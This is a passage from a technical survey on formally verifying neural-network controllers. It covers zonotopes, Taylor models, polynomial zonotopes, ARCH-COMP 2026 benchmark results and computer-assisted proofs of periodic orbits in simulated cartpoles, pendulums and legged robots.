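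Multiplying and factorising the matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, which is 64 for the cartpole and 157,464 for the humanoid. Computing the Jacobian takes roughly as much computation as n evaluations of the network. For a humanoid controller the size of the deep cartpole network, that would be about 6.6 million multiplications per step, far more than multiplying and factorising the matrices. State dimension alone therefore doesn't make Lohner's method impractical for proofs about single trajectories.

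Wide starting sets are harder to analyse because the linearisation error in e grows with the square of the box's width, and the Jacobian of a neural controller can vary greatly across a wide box.

### Zonotopes and order reduction

A zonotope is the set of points you get by adding vectors, called generators, to a centre, with each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope with n generators along the axes, but a zonotope can have many more, in any direction. A linear step multiplies the centre and every generator by J. This is exact, so an oscillator zonotope remains the true tilted square.

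Each step adds up to n generators for rounding and linearisation errors, plus one for every network unit whose activation function the computer has to approximate. The deep cartpole network could add 700 generators per step.

Order reduction keeps the list of generators short. It replaces the least important generators, usually short ones, with n generators along the axes, each as long as the sum of the replaced generators' absolute values in that variable. This encloses part of the set in a box, which brings back some wrapping error. A step with ρn generators takes about ρn³ multiplications.

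The loss can be small. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested classifiers with 200-unit layers, each of which added about 200 generators. Cutting the list to 128 shrank the area in which they could certify the classifier's answer by at most 1.3 percentage points. They also tried enclosing the discarded generators in a rotated box, but this never helped, because errors from individual units already lie along the axes.

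### Bounding several steps at once

Another way to reduce wrapping is to treat K simulator steps as one function and enclose the result in a box only at the end. For the oscillator, this means multiplying K Jacobians before taking absolute values. The table shows the growth over 2,000 steps.

| Steps between boxes | Growth of the box |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 8.2 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 710 |
| 500 | 2.6 |
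| 2,000 | 1.46 |

The last value is the true one. It exceeds 1.105 only because the final square is tilted and needs a larger upright box. Combining ten steps hardly helps, because the oscillator takes 628 steps to complete a cycle. To help much, the combined function has to cover a substantial part of the cycle.

For a neural controller, the combined function contains K copies of the network. Tracing linear bounds for every unit back to the first step takes about 8 billion multiplications for the deep cartpole network over ten steps and 850 billion over 100, excluding the physics. Zonotopes avoid this growth by carrying the dependence on the starting state forward from step to step.

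*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does something similar for systems in which recurrent networks, which pass internal values from one step to the next, represent both the plant (the physical system) and the controller. It tracks pairs of starting and current states with hybrid zonotopes, which also have variables that can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU unit that could be on or off needs one of these variables, and a set with b of them can have up to 2ᵇ separate pieces. The user can cap the number of these variables and accept looser linear bounds for the remaining units. Without a cap, the sets are exact for the networks, but not for the physical plant that one of them approximates.

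Working backward from the goal can also shorten the horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines this backward analysis with forward analysis from the starting set. If the forward set fits inside a set of states that are certain to reach the goal, neither analysis has to cover the whole run. The paper reports better performance than earlier methods, but computing backward through a network is difficult.

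### Taylor models and shrink wrapping

A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Take the product sin θ cos θ for θ between 0.7 and 0.9, which interval arithmetic made about 15 times too wide. Writing θ as 0.8 + 0.1ξ, with ξ between −1 and 1, and keeping terms up to the second degree gives

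sin θ cos θ ≈ 0.4998 − 0.0029ξ − 0.0100ξ²,

with a remainder of about ±0.0002. The resulting range is [0.4866, 0.5002], only about 4% wider than the true one. The linear terms of the sine and cosine largely cancel, as they should, because both polynomials use the same ξ.

To multiply two Taylor models with polynomials p₁ and p₂ and remainders I₁ and I₂, the computer multiplies the polynomials and drops any terms above the chosen degree. The new remainder is the range of p₁ times I₂, plus the range of p₂ times I₁, plus I₁I₂, plus a bound on the dropped terms. Remainders follow ordinary interval arithmetic, so once they grow large, wrapping and dependency errors return.

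Shrink wrapping deals with this by replacing a polynomial and its remainder with a slightly larger polynomial set that has no remainder. The simplest version encloses everything in an axis-aligned box and starts again with one linear term per variable. In n dimensions, the axis-aligned box around a rotated cube can be up to √n times as wide as the cube in every direction. That is 2 times for four variables and about 3.5 times for 12, where the box's volume can be about 3 million times the cube's.

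Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, reduce this loss by wrapping the physical and digital states separately. At every control step, their controllers, which aren't neural networks, plan several actions ahead and improve the plan by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the actions to lower a predicted cost. The planned actions are the digital state. A quadcopter confined to a vertical plane has six physical variables and eight planned actions, so wrapping both states together would require a 14-dimensional box.

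For each planned action, their method keeps the polynomial in the physical variables and turns only the remainder into a new variable, which adds no width. Before passing an action to the physical model, the program bounds all the terms that contain the new variables and adds those bounds back to the remainder. The physical model therefore needs polynomials in six variables rather than 14. At degree 3, each would have 84 terms instead of 680.

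The calculations were still slow. On one processor core, a five-second run with 50 control steps took 4,237 seconds for the quadcopter and 19,570 seconds (nearly five and a half hours) for a cartpole. The starting sets were tiny. The quadcopter's two positions started within 0.00001 of −1, and the cart's position had a range of 0.0001, with every other variable fixed.

The cartpole took longer even though it has only four physical variables. The gradient for its first planned action is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator, while the quadcopter's gradient has 75 terms in total. Here the size of the controller's formula seems to have mattered more than the dimension of the plant.

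### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes combine the two ideas. They have ordinary generators and also generators multiplied by products of shared factors, such as α₁α₂ or α₁², where each factor lies between −1 and 1, so they can represent curved sets. If the equations of motion use only sums and products, a step produces another polynomial zonotope with no approximation error, as long as the software keeps every term.

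Sines, sigmoids and other non-polynomial functions need a polynomial substitute and an error bound. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is accurate near the centre of the set but can be inaccurate farther away. For example, the Taylor series of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) around zero converges only for |x| < π, because the sigmoid's denominator is zero at x = iπ.

Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, chosen to be accurate across the whole interval. For the sigmoid between −4 and 4, a degree-10 Taylor polynomial has an error of 3.46, although the function only ranges from 0 to 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree has an error of 0.00044. Raising the degree increases the Taylor error but reduces the Chebyshev error.

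In complete control loops the advantage was much smaller. Xie and Alanwar measured the widest starting set each method could follow to the end of a run, using degree-4 polynomials. On a pendulum and two systems with nonlinear damping, Chebyshev polynomials allowed sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor method did. On the four-variable TORA system, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, the ratio was 1.34 with a sigmoid controller and 1.67 with a tanh controller. On six-variable adaptive cruise control, it was 1.05. Earlier experiments had given ratios of 1.33 to 1.38 on some of the simpler systems, but these fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 when they gave the Taylor method tighter error bounds.

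The comparison between methods is mainly by number of runs rather than seconds. On one of the damped systems, the Taylor method could cover the same starting sets by splitting them, but this required 1.4 to 3 times as many runs.

At the starting sets normally used for TORA and cruise control, the two methods' results agreed to eight digits because the sets were too narrow for the polynomials to matter. The boxes in a proof about a single trajectory, which may be 10⁻⁴⁰ wide, are also too narrow. ReLU controllers gained nothing either. Chebyshev polynomials are useful for wide sets and smooth activation functions, but wrapping the errors in a new axis-aligned box at every step still limited the results. Xie and Alanwar suggest Lohner's method as the remedy and leave it to future work.

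### How the costs grow with dimension

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set into smaller boxes, which reduces wrapping, dependency and linearisation errors. A computer can propagate the boxes in parallel, but cutting each of the n axes into k parts gives kⁿ boxes.

Taylor polynomials grow more slowly. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms, written "n + d choose d", and each state variable needs its own polynomial. Multiplying two of them and discarding terms above degree d takes up to "2n + d choose d" coefficient multiplications. At degree 4, this bound is 495 multiplications for the cartpole and 6.2 million for the humanoid.

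| System | State dimension | Lohner's method, n³ | Terms at degree 2 | Terms at degree 4 | Boxes with each axis halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 64 | 15 | 70 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1,728 | 91 | 1,820 | 4,096 |
| Walker | 18 | 5,832 | 190 | 7,315 | 262,144 |
| Humanoid | 54 | 157,464 | 1,540 | 424,270 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

These are worst cases. Many polynomial terms may be zero, and only axes where the starting set has nonzero width need splitting. Adaptive splitting can also focus on the axes that cause most of the error. Even so, general degree-4 polynomials for the humanoid's 54 variables would together have 23 million coefficients before being passed through a neural network.

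### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verification tools, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. The tools compute reachable sets, which contain all the states a system can be in at a given time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA mainly uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the physics and splits the starting set. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat faces).

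In the table, a plain number is the time in seconds to prove the required property. "Violated" means the tool found that the property fails, and a dash means no result is listed. Network sizes give the number of hidden layers and units per layer where the report states them.

| Benchmark | State dimension | Network | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
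| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 1 s (20) | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | nine of 5 × 20 | 10 s (10) | mixed, under 0.3 | mixed, under 0.4 | – | mixed, under 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 3 layers | 20 s (20) | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
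| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | not given | 1 s (20) | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | 4 | not given | 0.4 s (20) | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
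| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Cartpole | 4 | not given | 10 s (500) | 227, smaller start | unknown | – | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Airplane | 12 | not given | 2 s (20) | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
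| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |

The collision-avoidance row covers several starting climb rates, some safe and some unsafe. CROWN-Reach's cartpole result appears under "Balancing", which is presumably the same task. The attitude-control result is a violation in the immrax table but a proof in the accompanying text.

The better representations succeed on TORA, whose cart is the same harmonic oscillator as before apart from a small push from the rotating weight. Upright boxes are useless for that oscillator over 20 seconds, but CORA proved that all four of TORA's variables stay between −2 and 2 for that long. CROWN-Reach proved the same using 12 starting boxes, and JuliaReach using 240.

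### Twelve-dimensional plants

The airplane and the quadrotor have the most state variables in the competition, but only the quadrotor result shows that a tool can follow a wide set in 12 dimensions. On the airplane, the tools only had to find one trajectory that violates the requirement, and JuliaReach found one within seven control steps. The tools still enclose such trajectories rigorously, much as Cyranka and colleagues enclosed persistent solutions.

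The quadrotor's three positions and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches the required height and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six variables, which took about 10 seconds. Covering the full set would take 10¹² boxes of that size and, at the same speed, about 300,000 years.

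On every continuous benchmark, JuliaReach kept only first-degree terms in the state variables. This avoids rapid growth in the number of polynomial terms but leaves larger errors, which splitting then has to reduce.

State dimension didn't determine which problems were hard. CORA solved the 12-dimensional quadrotor problem in 33 seconds, while no tool solved the four-dimensional docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the docking problem's nonlinear safety rule, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grew out of control before the rule became relevant. JuliaReach solved a version with half the range of starting velocities.

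Training made a larger difference on the navigation task, which has two controllers of the same size. One was trained in the standard way, on single points, and the other on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the other.

### Cartpole and longer horizons

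The cartpole benchmark is the closest to the 2023 study, and its 500 control steps match the length of that study's cartpole training episodes. The controller must bring the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to within 0.001 of zero by the eight-second mark and keep them there until the ten-second mark.

CORA proved this for a starting set with 40% of the intended width in each variable, or 2.6% of the volume. The pole starts within 0.04 radians of upright, so it never has to swing up. The physics is also simpler, because the controller sets the cart's acceleration directly and the pole's motion doesn't affect the cart. Covering the full starting set would take 81 boxes of the same size and about five hours, if the outer boxes were no harder to verify than the central one.

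Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make this benchmark difficult for most tools. All the other benchmarks have 10 to 50 control steps, so excess width can compound over 20 to 100 times as many steps in a 1,000-step episode.

The analysis can run for many steps when the controller draws trajectories together faster than errors accumulate. With a starting set 40 times the usual width, Xie and Alanwar followed TORA for more than 640 control steps with both kinds of polynomial. The chaotic walkers that Young and Pugeault measured lack this contraction.

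### Progress and limits

The 2026 competition reused the 12 benchmarks and the hardware of 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its time on the less robust double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and on TORA with the ReLU controller from 232 seconds to 66. These gains shortened the analysis of problems that were already solvable but did not make larger ones solvable, though one year is too short to establish a trend.

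All four tools ran on the same competition server, so hardware differences don't explain the running times. Differences in programming language and in how teams tuned their settings for individual benchmarks might. CROWN-Reach and immrax can also use a graphics card for parallel work, but the listed server specification includes a 64-core processor and no graphics card. Unlike the other tools, immrax assumes that the controller updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the system, which is why immrax found a violation on the single pendulum where the other three tools proved the property.

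The participants also chose the benchmarks in an open forum, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their choice may favour some tools. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the deep cartpole network, with 700 hidden units, would be among the largest. None of the plants has more than 12 state variables or walks on legs. The competition therefore provides no direct evidence about the hopper, walker or humanoid.

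## Proving periodic orbits in larger state spaces

To prove that a periodic orbit exists, the computer can treat all the states of the orbit as the unknowns of one system of equations, then prove that the system has a solution close to the numerical one. This avoids having to keep an interval box small throughout a long simulation. Cyranka and colleagues used this method to prove theorems about the deep cartpole network, even though they couldn't bound the penalties along its long trajectories. The system grows with both the state dimension and the number of steps in the orbit.

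### The Newton-type theorem

The proof uses a theorem about equations of the form G(x) = 0, where G takes n numbers and returns n numbers. The computer needs an approximate solution x̄, a radius r* and a matrix A, which is usually a numerical inverse of DG(x̄), the Jacobian of G at x̄. The size ‖x‖ of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, and the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Interval arithmetic then supplies three bounds:

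‖A G(x̄)‖ ≤ Y

‖I − A DG(x̄)‖ ≤ Z₀

‖A(DG(x̄ + δ) − DG(x̄))‖ ≤ Z₂ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r*

Y bounds the correction that one Newton step would make to x̄, so it measures how good the approximate solution is. Z₀ measures how far A is from a true inverse. Z₂ measures how much the Jacobian can change within distance r* of x̄.

If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, then G has exactly one zero within r* of x̄, and its distance from x̄ is at most Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂).

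This holds because T(x) = x − A G(x) multiplies the distance between any two points in this region by at most Z₀ + Z₂, which is less than 1. Applying T repeatedly, starting from x̄, would move the point by at most Y in the first step, at most (Z₀ + Z₂)Y in the second, and so on. These steps add up to at most Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) and converge to a point that T leaves unchanged, where G is zero.

The computer can find x̄ and A with ordinary rounded arithmetic, because only the three bounds have to be rigorous. A completed proof is valid even if A is a poor choice, though a poor choice can make the attempt fail.

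Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, give a short proof of a version that merges Z₀ and Z₂ into one bound. They apply it to an equilibrium of a three-variable system in a few lines of code. Both bounds are below 10⁻¹⁴, and they locate the equilibrium to within 10⁻¹⁶.

### Writing an orbit as equations

Let g be the simulator map, with p state variables. An orbit of m steps consists of m states that satisfy

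x₁ − g(x₀) = 0

x₂ − g(x₁) = 0

⋮

x₀ − g(xₘ₋₁) + (2πj, 0, …, 0) = 0.

The last equation closes the orbit. Its extra term allows the angle, here the first variable, to advance by j full turns. There are pm equations and pm unknowns. (The 2023 paper prints m + 1 states in its version but gives the system pm unknowns, which fits m states.)

The smallest interesting case has one variable and two steps. Take the logistic map g(s) = 3.2s(1 − s), which soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. With x₀ = 0.51 and x₁ = 0.80, the equations are slightly off:

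x₀ − g(x₁) = −0.002 and x₁ − g(x₀) = 0.00032.

The slope of g is 3.2 − 6.4s, so the Jacobian has rows (1, 1.92) and (0.064, 1). Its inverse is close to the matrix A with rows (1.14, −2.19) and (−0.073, 1.14). Multiplying A by the two errors gives −0.00298 and 0.00051, so we can take Y = 0.003. The product of A and the Jacobian differs from the identity matrix by at most Z₀ = 0.0014. If each state moves by up to r*, the slopes change by up to 6.4r*. The largest absolute row sum of A is 3.33, so Z₂ = 21.4r*, which is 0.214 when r* = 0.01.

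The sum Z₀ + Z₂ is about 0.215, which is less than 1, and 0.003/(1 − 0.215) is less than 0.0039, which is less than r*. The map therefore has a true two-step orbit within 0.0039 of the guess. Its states are about 0.5130 and 0.7995, too far apart to be a single resting state, which would satisfy the equations trivially.

### Why the boxes stay small

In the orbit equations, every step starts from a known numerical state, so the interval calculation for that step starts with almost no width. Wrapping and dependency errors can build up only within one step, including one pass through the network. In a long simulation, each step instead starts from a box that already contains the errors of all the earlier steps.

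The errors of different steps still affect one another, but they do so through A. Let Jₖ be the Jacobian of the simulator map at step k. If small errors eₖ disturb the equations, the states shift by amounts vₖ that satisfy vₖ₊₁ = Jₖvₖ + eₖ. After a full lap, the shift has to return to its starting value, which requires

(I − M)v₀ = E, with M = Jₘ₋₁⋯J₁J₀.

E is the sum of the errors, each carried through the remaining steps to the end of the lap. M is called the monodromy matrix, and its eigenvalues, called multipliers, are the factors by which small differences grow in one lap. The computer keeps the signs when it multiplies the Jacobians and takes absolute values only when it measures A, so terms of opposite sign can cancel, as they do for true differences between trajectories.

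The system's true sensitivity to small errors still affects an orbit proof, but high sensitivity can cause less difficulty than a growth factor close to 1. Suppose there is one state variable and each step multiplies differences by a positive constant a. The orbit equations then multiply errors by 1/|1 − a|, the largest row sum of the inverse Jacobian, whatever the length of the orbit. Young and Pugeault measured a growth rate of 0.16 per step for chaotic walkers, which gives a ≈ 1.17. Over 200 steps, a forward simulation would multiply an initial error by about 8 × 10¹³, while the orbit equations multiply errors by only 5.8. If a is 1.0001, the simulation barely enlarges the error, but the orbit equations multiply errors by 10,000.

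An orbit proof can therefore succeed despite strong instability. It is difficult when differences in some direction neither grow nor shrink, because I − M is then nearly singular.

For a wide network, the orbit equations need much less precision than following a box around the orbit. With layer-by-layer interval bounds, the box grows by an estimated factor of 15 per step, so following it around the 74-step orbit would take about 290 bits of precision for the growth alone. In the orbit equations, the deep network's estimated 110-fold excess width enters each equation once, which requires about seven bits in total.

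### Size and cost

The Jacobian DG has one row and one column for each unknown. The table gives its size for three orbits from the 2023 study and for a hypothetical one-second humanoid gait with 5-millisecond time steps. A dense matrix stores every entry, here in double precision. The last two columns give the order of magnitude of the work with and without dense matrices.

| Orbit | Steps | State dimension | Unknowns | Dense matrix | Dense inversion, (pm)³ | Block factorisation, mp³ |
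|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, shortest under the Landajuela formula | 28 | 2 | 56 | 25 kB | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10² |
| Cartpole, deep network | 74 | 4 | 296 | 0.7 MB | 3 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10³ |
| Pendulum, longest | 1,870 | 2 | 3,740 | 0.11 GB | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁴ |
| Humanoid gait | 200 | 54 | 10,800 | 0.93 GB | 1 × 10¹² | 3 × 10⁷ |

Even for the dense humanoid calculation, one processor core performing ten billion operations per second would need only a few minutes to invert the matrix. Storing intervals instead of single numbers doubles the memory to about 1.9 GB.

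Each row of blocks in this matrix contains an identity matrix, one block −Jₖ, and zeros elsewhere. For the humanoid, the Jacobians take up less than 5 MB. A block-cyclic solver uses this pattern by eliminating one state at a time until only a p × p system remains. The work grows in proportion to m instead of m³, which reduces it by a factor of about 40,000 for 200 steps. Multiplying the Jacobians together directly would lose accuracy, because with a growth rate of 0.16 the product has entries near 10¹⁴ and double precision keeps only 16 digits. Solvers that rotate the coordinates during elimination, as Lohner's method does, avoid this loss.

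Bounding the row sums in the theorem requires every entry of A, which is dense even though DG isn't. The computer can generate A from the factored blocks one row of blocks at a time, so the full matrix never has to be in memory. This takes about m²p³ operations, which is 6 billion for the humanoid.

Computing DG could take more computation than the linear algebra if the program differentiates each simulation step with respect to unknowns that don't affect it. Cyranka and colleagues use automatic differentiation, in which a program applies the rules of calculus to each operation of the simulator. Differentiating every step of the humanoid gait with respect to all 10,800 unknowns would produce about 2.2 million columns of derivatives. Each step depends on only 54 of those unknowns, so the program needs to compute only 10,800 columns in total.

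Letting each equation span several steps would also shrink the system. With ten steps per equation, the gait would have 1,080 unknowns and a dense matrix of 9 MB, but wrapping would build up over ten steps in every equation.

### Orbit proofs in other fields

Mathematicians have proved that periodic orbits exist in much larger systems than these. The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid have infinitely many state variables, because the state is a velocity at every point in space. In *Spontaneous periodic orbits in the Navier-Stokes flow*, van den Berg, Breden and colleagues (2019) proved the existence of two periodic flows driven by a constant force. They wrote each flow as a Fourier series, a sum of waves in space and time, and applied a theorem of the same type to its coefficients.

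They had to control the infinitely many waves that the computer leaves out, which requires long estimates by hand and an extra bound, Z₁. Simulated robots have finitely many state variables, so an orbit proof for them needs neither. The two flows nevertheless show what large proofs of this kind cost:

| Viscosity | Waves in the numerical solution | After using symmetry | Proved error | Memory | Processor time |
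|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.286 | about 28,000 | about 1,800 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 GB | 6 days |
| 0.265 | about 61,000 | about 3,800 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 110 GB | 95 days |

The first two counts are calculated from the published ranges of wave numbers. The matrices in the proof cover many more waves than the numerical solution does. For comparison, 10 GB would hold a dense matrix for about 35,000 unknowns, more than three times as many as the humanoid gait has. Lowering the viscosity by 7% increased the memory required 11-fold and the time 16-fold. Van den Berg and colleagues say that memory limits prevented them from proving fully three-dimensional flows.

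The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simpler model of unstable flame fronts, also has infinitely many state variables. *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (2007) reports proofs of several periodic orbits for values of the equation's parameter between 0.032 and 0.127. In *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016), Figueras and de la Llave wrote the equation's periodic orbits as zeros of a function, found them with Newton's method and verified them with interval arithmetic. *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017) gives a computer-assisted proof of symbolic dynamics, a form of chaos in which trajectories can follow many sequences of patterns.

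Delay equations, in which the rate of change depends on the past, are infinite-dimensional too, because their state includes a stretch of history. *Computer-assisted proofs of periodic solutions of state-dependent delay equations beyond perturbative regimes* (2026) proves that a periodic solution exists within 2.06 × 10⁻⁷ of a trigonometric sum of order 150. A constant in one of the error estimates grew rapidly with the order, so adding more terms to the sum didn't simply make the proof easier.

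For systems with fewer variables, researchers often prove orbits with CAPD, a general library for rigorous simulation. *CAPD::DynSys* (2020), which describes the library, cites proofs for the Lorenz and Rössler systems and for a small body under the gravity of Jupiter and the Sun. Such proofs usually follow a box from a cross-section of the state space back to the same cross-section, so wrapping accumulates over all or part of a lap.

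For neural networks, the closest precedent is *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics* (Kuehn and Queirolo, 2022). It proves several hundred Hopf bifurcations in recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves. At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state changes stability as a parameter varies, and a small oscillation appears beside it. The proofs therefore imply several hundred periodic orbits without enclosing each one separately. Queirolo's *Walter Benjamin Fellowship Final Report* describes her continuation of this work, which ran until September 2024. The networks in the 2022 paper don't control a physical system, so its results don't cover the combination of network and mechanics in the cartpole proofs.

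### What limits an orbit proof

The Navier–Stokes proofs were limited by linear algebra, but a humanoid gait would not be. The next candidate is Z₂, because interval bounds on the Jacobian of a wide network are loose. Z₂ is roughly proportional to the radius, Z₂ = Cr*, and C was 21.4 in the logistic example. If Z₀ is negligible, the best choice of r* is 1/(2C), and the proof then succeeds whenever

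Y ≤ 1/(4C).

Suppose that A multiplies errors by up to 1,000, that the Jacobian of one step changes by 100 per unit change in the state, and that interval bounds overstate this change 110-fold. These values are fairly pessimistic for the cartpole. They give C ≈ 10⁷, so Y must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Newton's method in double precision can leave an error of about 10⁻¹⁵ in each equation, which makes Y about 10⁻¹². The proof would succeed because Y is about four orders of magnitude below this limit, and higher precision would widen the margin.

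ReLU networks can be even easier, because only the physics contributes to Z₂ as long as no unit switches on or off within the radius. If a unit does switch, G is not smooth there, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Cyranka and colleagues usually start with a radius of r* = 10⁻⁴ and reduce it if the proof fails. Hénot and Takayasu instead compute Y first and set the radius to 10Y. If Y = 10⁻¹², this radius would be ten million times smaller than 10⁻⁴, and Z₂ would shrink in the same proportion. However, the proof would then rule out other orbits only in a much smaller region.

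Finding the orbit is therefore more likely to be the limiting step than proving it exists. Newton's method is also certain to converge when Y ≤ 1/(4C), but a rough candidate has a large Y. The method often converges from rougher candidates than this inequality allows, but it still needs a trajectory that nearly closes.

If a gait attracts nearby trajectories, a long simulation will settle into it. Any periodic orbits of the chaotic walker and cheetah policies are probably unstable and hard to find, because a simulation won't settle into them and may take very long to return close to an earlier state. The average number of steps before such a return grows roughly as (1/ε)ᴰ, where ε is the distance from the earlier state as a fraction of the trajectory's overall size, and D is the dimension of the set that the trajectory fills. A return to within 1% takes about 10,000 steps if D is 2 and a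 trillion if D is 6.

### When the step size doesn't fit the motion

A repeating motion in continuous time may have no exact counterpart in a simulator, because its period may not be a whole number of steps. Cyranka and colleagues illustrate this with the harmonic oscillator in polar coordinates, where each Euler step adds h to the angle and leaves the distance from the origin unchanged. With h = 0.01, a full turn takes 2π/0.01, or about 628.3 steps. After 628 steps, the oscillator is 0.0032 radians short of its starting point. After 71,000 steps and 113 turns, it misses by 0.00006 radians, but it never returns exactly because π is irrational.

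Such motion is called quasi-periodic. It fills a closed loop without ever repeating exactly, so the orbit equations have no solution. Like a periodic orbit, it can stay away from the target forever, and the two may look identical on a plot.

A small change in the step size can make the period a whole number of steps. With h = 2π/628, which is 0.05% larger than 0.01, the oscillator repeats exactly after 628 steps. Cyranka and colleagues use the same idea when a proof at a fixed step size fails. They treat h as an unknown and add the equation η(x₀) = 0, where η is usually linear, to fix which point of the loop is the start. The 74-step cartpole orbit then has 297 unknowns.

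Apart from the ten orbits of the Landajuela formula, the pendulum tables have 109 entries. Of these, 52 hold at exactly the stated step size and 57 needed an adjustable one. For one formula at a nominal step of 0.05, the tables list orbits of both 26 and 27 steps, but only the 26-step orbits hold at exactly 0.05.

The 74-step orbit of the deep cartpole network takes about 0.726 seconds. This is not a whole number of steps at the training step size of 0.01 seconds (it would be 72.6), so the proof uses a step size of 0.009808 instead. If the duration of the motion hardly depends on the step size, a 73-step version probably exists at a step size of about 0.00994, which is closer to the training value but still not equal to it.

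Continuous-time proofs often treat the period as an unknown too. The Navier–Stokes proofs solve for the frequency. In *Chaotic braided solutions via rigorous numerics*, van den Berg and Lessard solve for the period of an orbit of the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a model of pattern formation, by adding one equation that fixes the energy. In both cases, the period is a property of the solution, so solving for it doesn't change the equation of motion. Changing a simulator's step size, however, changes the map itself, so the four cartpole theorems are about simulators that nobody used for training.

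Van den Berg and Lessard also proved that their orbit exists for every value of the equation's parameter in an interval, by covering the interval with many small pieces. The same technique could establish how an orbit of a neural controller changes over a range of masses or friction coefficients.

### Forward travel and other symmetries

A walking robot returns to the same posture further along the ground, so its forward position doesn't repeat. The orbit equations could allow for this with a shift d in the last equation, similar to the term for full turns. The shift alone isn't enough on flat ground if the controller doesn't observe the robot's forward position, because moving the whole gait forward by any distance gives another solution. The theorem can't apply in this case, since it would prove that a solution is the only one nearby.

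If e is the direction of forward travel, then the Jacobian satisfies Jₖe = e at every step, because a robot that starts one centimetre further forward stays one centimetre further forward. M therefore has a multiplier of exactly 1, so I − M has no inverse, and Z₀ can't be less than 1 for any choice of A, even with more precision.

The remedy is to remove the position from the state, as the Gymnasium hopper's observations do. Without the humanoid's horizontal position and heading, the 200-step gait has 10,200 unknowns. The velocities must then be measured relative to the robot's heading. A periodic orbit in the reduced variables may correspond to a robot walking in a straight line or in a large circle.

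The same problem affects the cartpole formulas, which don't use the cart's position. With a fixed step size, the theorem can't confirm an orbit in all four variables for any of these formulas. The appendix lists cartpole orbits only for the deep network.

Other symmetries can also reduce the computation the proof needs. Van den Berg and colleagues used a group of 16 symmetries to reduce the number of independent waves by a factor of 16. If a robot and its controller are exactly symmetric between left and right, a symmetric gait repeats in mirror image after half a cycle. The computer can then solve for 100 states instead of 200, which reduces the dense matrix to a quarter of its size and the work of inverting it to an eighth. Ordinary training doesn't produce an exactly symmetric network, so the designers would have to build the symmetry in.

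### Are the proved orbits stable?

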